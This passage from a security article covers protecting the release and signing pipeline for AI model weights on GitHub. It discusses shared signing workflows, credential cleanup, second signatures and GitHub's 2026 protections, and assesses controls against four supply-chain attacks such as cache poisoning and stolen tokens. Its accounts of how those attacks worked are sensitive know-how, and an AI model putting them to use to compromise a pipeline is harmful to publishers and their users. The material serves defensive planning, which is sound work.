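The drawback is that every model now carries the same signing identity, so anyone who takes over the shared workflow file can sign all of them. If the file is public, strangers can call it, so the workflow should begin by checking who owns the calling repository and stop if the call comes from outside the lab. A stranger can't remove that check without changing the file, and a copy in another repository would have a different signing identity.

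The shared repository needs stronger protection than any of its callers. *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (Houwing, 2026) recommends branch and tag rules, immutable releases, reviewed workflows and locked dependencies for repositories that host shared actions. The same advice applies to a shared signing workflow.

A reusable workflow can also sign the wrong files. If Example Lab's test job passed altered weights to a reusable workflow that didn't check their digests, the workflow would give them a valid signature under the lab's name.

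### Old tokens and staff logins

The simplest control in this section is deleting unused credentials. The Ultralytics attacker uploaded two versions with an API token the project had stopped using, and the tj-actions attacker waited 95 days before using a stolen token. A lab should list the tokens that can write to its repositories or upload to its model hub, delete the idle ones and give the others an expiry date. The work is tedious, and something unexpected usually breaks. Mistakes can also go unnoticed, as when Cline's staff deleted the wrong token and believed the right one was gone.

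GitHub has made classic personal access tokens (PATs) easier to replace. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs*, reports that on 13 October it added narrower permissions for GitHub Apps, which are software accounts that can stand in for a person's token, and made it simpler to move users to tokens that expire. According to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026), npm aims in January 2027 to end direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor login. A new type of token can stage a version for approval but not publish it directly, though it can still make other changes, such as which version a label points to.

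If an employee signs models through a browser, the login is the signing credential. The strongest common protection is a passkey or hardware security key. These work only at the genuine website's address, so an employee who lands on a fake login page has nothing useful to type into it. The lab has to buy and register the keys, and plan for lost ones.

Such a login does not help if malware on the employee's computer copies a session or token afterward. Account recovery can also bypass it. In InfoQ's article, one developer describes paying eight dollars for the expired email domain of an npm package's sole maintainer. A password reset would then have given the developer control of the package, which about 70,000 companies used. If the lab uses an email address for keyless signing, it probably has to keep the domain for as long as anyone accepts the address as a signer, which could be years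 after the last release.

Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. A lab that runs its own login server could apply a similar delay to its signing account. The delay helps only if the owner sees the warning in time, and some developers quoted by InfoQ thought three days was far too short for anyone on holiday.

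### Scans and alerts

Setting up zizmor to scan workflow files takes minutes. Most of the work is in reviewing the results, since most of its reports in the test by Fares and colleagues matched no real weakness. An alternative is GitHub's own scanner, CodeQL, which has covered workflow files for all users since April 2025. GitHub (2025) said the preview found over 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in 158,000 repositories, or about five for each, though these may also include false positives.

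Scanning is more useful on a file like `sign.yml`, which contains little that a scanner could flag by mistake, so any warning deserves attention. The lab should also scan `example-lab/heron`, because an attacker is more likely to start there. A scanner can't detect a stolen account or an administrator's exemption, because neither appears in the workflow file.

An alert on releases from failed runs would have caught the TanStack attack early, according to SLSA. A lab could add one to the log monitor it should already have. When a new signature appears under the lab's identity, a script looks up the run at the address in the certificate, waits for it to end and sends an alert if it failed. The script can also compare the signed hashes with the release register and send an alert if they don't match, which would catch an attacker who avoids breaking the tests.

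The alert comes after signing, so someone may already have downloaded the model. Like the log monitor, the script should run under an account with no connection to the release pipeline.

### A second signature from a separate identity

One of the developers InfoQ quotes put the basic weakness of pipeline signing bluntly: if attackers control the build system, "it'll merrily sign the compromised packages as well." A lab can respond by having a second party sign the same model under an identity that the pipeline can't use. For Heron, a member of the training team could check the converted files against the register and sign them at a browser with a company login. The user then verifies the folder twice, once for each expected identity. (The lab should publish the second signature outside the model's folder, so that the extra file doesn't interfere with the check of the first.)

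Requiring a second signer means an attacker has to compromise two separate systems. If both signers use the same GitHub account, laptop or administrator, one compromise may be enough to get both signatures. Holding the second signer's key in hardware would separate them more firmly. The second signer also has to check what the pipeline produced before signing it, because an unchecked signature adds no evidence that the release is legitimate.

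The larger burden of requiring two signatures falls on users, who have to know both signing identities and reject any model that lacks either signature. If a user accepts just one, an attacker who can produce that signature can omit the other, so the second signature adds no protection. Requiring both is therefore most practical where an administrator sets the verification policy once for a whole organisation.

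### GitHub's changes in 2026

GitHub changed several features that attackers had used, in some cases by altering the default. Houwing stresses that many of the new protections are still optional for existing organisations. InfoQ similarly complains that only moderate changes apply automatically, so projects have to opt in to the strongest.

**Safer checkout.** In June 2026, GitHub released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard action for fetching a repository's files. It refuses to fetch an outsider's pull request in a workflow started by `pull_request_target`, or in a follow-on workflow that a pull request set off. GitHub planned to bring this change to older versions on 16 July but postponed it. According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, workflows that use a tag such as `v4` have since received it. Version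 1 has not, and workflows pinned to a commit need an update. The new default does not stop a script that downloads the outsider's code with a Git command, or a workflow started by a comment on an issue. A maintainer can also switch it off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting.

**Read-only caches.** Also in June, GitHub made the default branch's cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger. Jobs started by a push, a schedule or a maintainer's manual command can still write to it, so an attacker who gets code into one of those jobs, perhaps through a compromised library, can poison the cache for the next release. The change also doesn't restrict what the release job restores from the cache.

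**Cache modes.** In September, GitHub added a setting called `cache-mode`, which limits the cache access of a single workflow or job. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, describes it as a response to the recent cache attacks. The setting would let Example Lab stop its test jobs from writing to a cache even when an employee starts them. Each project has to turn it on, and a job with read-only access can still run a poisoned file from the cache.

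**Execution protections.** Anyone with write access to a repository can normally start its workflows. When GitHub (2026) previewed new protections on 18 June, it explained that it had also been taking the workflow file from whichever commit triggered the run, regardless of who had pushed it. The Red Hat attacker exploited this. Administrators can now restrict which people and events can start a workflow, and GitHub applies these rules before the run begins. When the feature became generally available on 17 September, it also let a rule cover a single workflow file, as Smith (2026) describes in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*. Example Lab could let every developer run the tests but only three people run `sign.yml`, though this would not stop an attacker who had stolen one of those three accounts.

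GitHub announced in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would no longer run workflows on the `pull_request_target` trigger unless an administrator had allowed it. GitHub had planned the change for 2 November, but postponed it by a month and scheduled two-hour trials for 9 and 16 November. Projects that depend on the trigger can exempt particular files, but these are also the projects most likely to be at risk. Other triggers remain open to strangers. Two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), count "a handful" that let a stranger start a workflow with possible access to secrets.

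GitHub has also begun to hold suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until the owner approves them, in response to attackers who push malicious workflows with stolen credentials. TechRepublic reports that the decision rests with the owner, so the protection depends on the owner recognising a malicious run.

**Dependency locking.** GitHub (2026) previewed lockfiles for workflows on 14 October and made them generally available on 28 October. A command records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including the actions those actions call and any reusable workflows. GitHub then runs the recorded commits, even if somebody moves a tag. Lockfiles therefore cover nested actions, which ordinary pinning does not. If Heron's release had used a lockfile in March 2025, the nested call to `reviewdog/action-setup@v1` would have fetched the old, clean commit.

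Teams adopt lockfiles one workflow at a time, though an administrator can require them everywhere. GitHub warns that a lockfile doesn't show that the locked code is safe, so a team that creates one during an attack may lock in the malicious version. The lockfile covers actions, so it presumably doesn't pin the scripts or container images that an action downloads as it runs. Reviewers also have to read changes to the file. Khan's planned attack on Angular relied on a maintainer approving a routine update without noticing that one hash had changed.

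In its March roadmap, GitHub described a network firewall that would run outside the runner's virtual machine, where an attacker with full control of the machine couldn't disable it. Administrators would first watch which addresses their jobs contact, then block all others. GitHub hoped to open a public preview within six to nine months. As of its July summary, the firewall was still in technical preview and could only log traffic. GitHub has not announced blocking since.

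A firewall that blocks unapproved connections would still leave a signing job partly exposed, because the job has to reach GitHub's token service, Fulcio and Rekor in order to sign, and malicious code inside it could reach them too. The firewall could stop the code from sending the token to another computer or downloading altered weights from an unfamiliar address. Attacking weights would then be harder than attacking a small package, because the malicious code would have to produce gigabytes of altered files on the runner itself.

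### The controls against four attacks

Each counterfactual judgement in this table assumes that the project had added the one control being judged at the time, that everything else was the same, and that the attacker did not change plans. For tj-actions, "the project" means one that called the altered action by a tag. The firewall is not in the table because it can't yet block anything.

| Control | Ultralytics | tj-actions | TanStack | Red Hat |
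|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit pins or a lockfile | Missed: the code came through a branch name and a cache | Blocked: moving the tags would have had no effect | Missed: the code came through a cache | Missed: the attacker wrote the workflow |
| Building and publishing in separate jobs | Missed: the build job would have passed on the altered package | Limited: only one job's secrets would have leaked | Blocked: the tests failed, so the publishing job would not have started | Missed: the attacker wrote the workflow |
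| Approval in an environment that the registry requires | Limited: a reviewer might have refused 8.3.41 but not 8.3.42 | Limited: secrets kept in the environment would have been safe from other jobs | Missed: the release looked routine | Blocked, if the environment admitted only the main branch |
| No cache in the release job | Limited: stops the first two versions | Missed: the attack used no cache | Blocked: the malware could not have entered the job | Missed: the attack used no cache |
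| Old tokens removed | Limited: stops the last two versions | Limited: the SpotBugs token might have been dead by March | Missed: the malware used a fresh identity token | Limited at most: nobody has shown which credential the thief had |
| Phishing-resistant login | Missed: nobody phished a login | Missed: the attacker stole tokens from workflows | Missed: nobody phished a login | Missed, if malware took the credentials as Boost Security suspects |
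| Scanning with zizmor | Limited: a warning about the trigger, if someone acted on it | Limited: a warning about the movable tag | Limited: the workflow's author already knew of the danger | Missed: the attacker's file was never in the scanned code |
| Alert on releases from failed runs | Missed: no report of a failed run | Missed: the attack made no release | Limited: a warning before the second batch | Missed: no report of a failed run |
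| Second signature that users require | Limited: a maintainer might have signed 8.3.42 | Missed: the attack stole secrets | Blocked, if the signer checked the run | Blocked, if the signer used a separate account |
| Safer checkout default | Missed: the attack used a branch name | Limited: might have prevented the first theft, at SpotBugs | Blocked, if the workflow used GitHub's checkout action | Missed: the attacker had write access |
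| `pull_request_target` blocked | Blocked, unless the project had exempted its formatting workflow | Limited: might have prevented the theft at SpotBugs | Blocked, unless the project had exempted its size check | Missed: the attacker had write access |
| Read-only caches for untrusted triggers | Limited: the attacker also held tokens with write access | Missed: the attack used no cache | Blocked: the pull request could not have poisoned the cache | Missed: the attack used no cache |
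| Only named people may start a release | Limited: stops the bot's release but not the chief executive's | Missed: authorised people started the jobs | Missed: a maintainer started the release | Limited: fails if the stolen account was on the list |

The TanStack column has the most blocks because that attack relied on several weaknesses in a row, and removing any one would have stopped it. The attacker could have looked for another way in, so those entries are the least certain to hold against a repeat. The Red Hat column has the most misses because an attacker with write access can ignore most precautions in the project's own workflow files, which leaves the checks made by people outside the project.

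Phishing-resistant login would not have stopped any of the four attacks, because they all went through GitHub workflows or stolen tokens. It still matters for a publisher that signs under an email address, as IBM did with Granite, because the login is then the obvious target.

The table also leaves out the digest check, which works for weights but not for packages. If someone poisoned the cache in `example-lab/heron` as the TanStack attacker did, their code could alter the converted model, but the signing job would reject it at step 6. If someone pushed a counterfeit `sign.yml` to a temporary branch of the signing repository, as happened at Red Hat, Fulcio would issue a certificate naming that branch, and users would reject the model. An attacker who could also change the main branch could remove both the digest check and the approval. The signature would then match both values that Heron's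 users expect, and only users who also required the training team's signature would reject the model.
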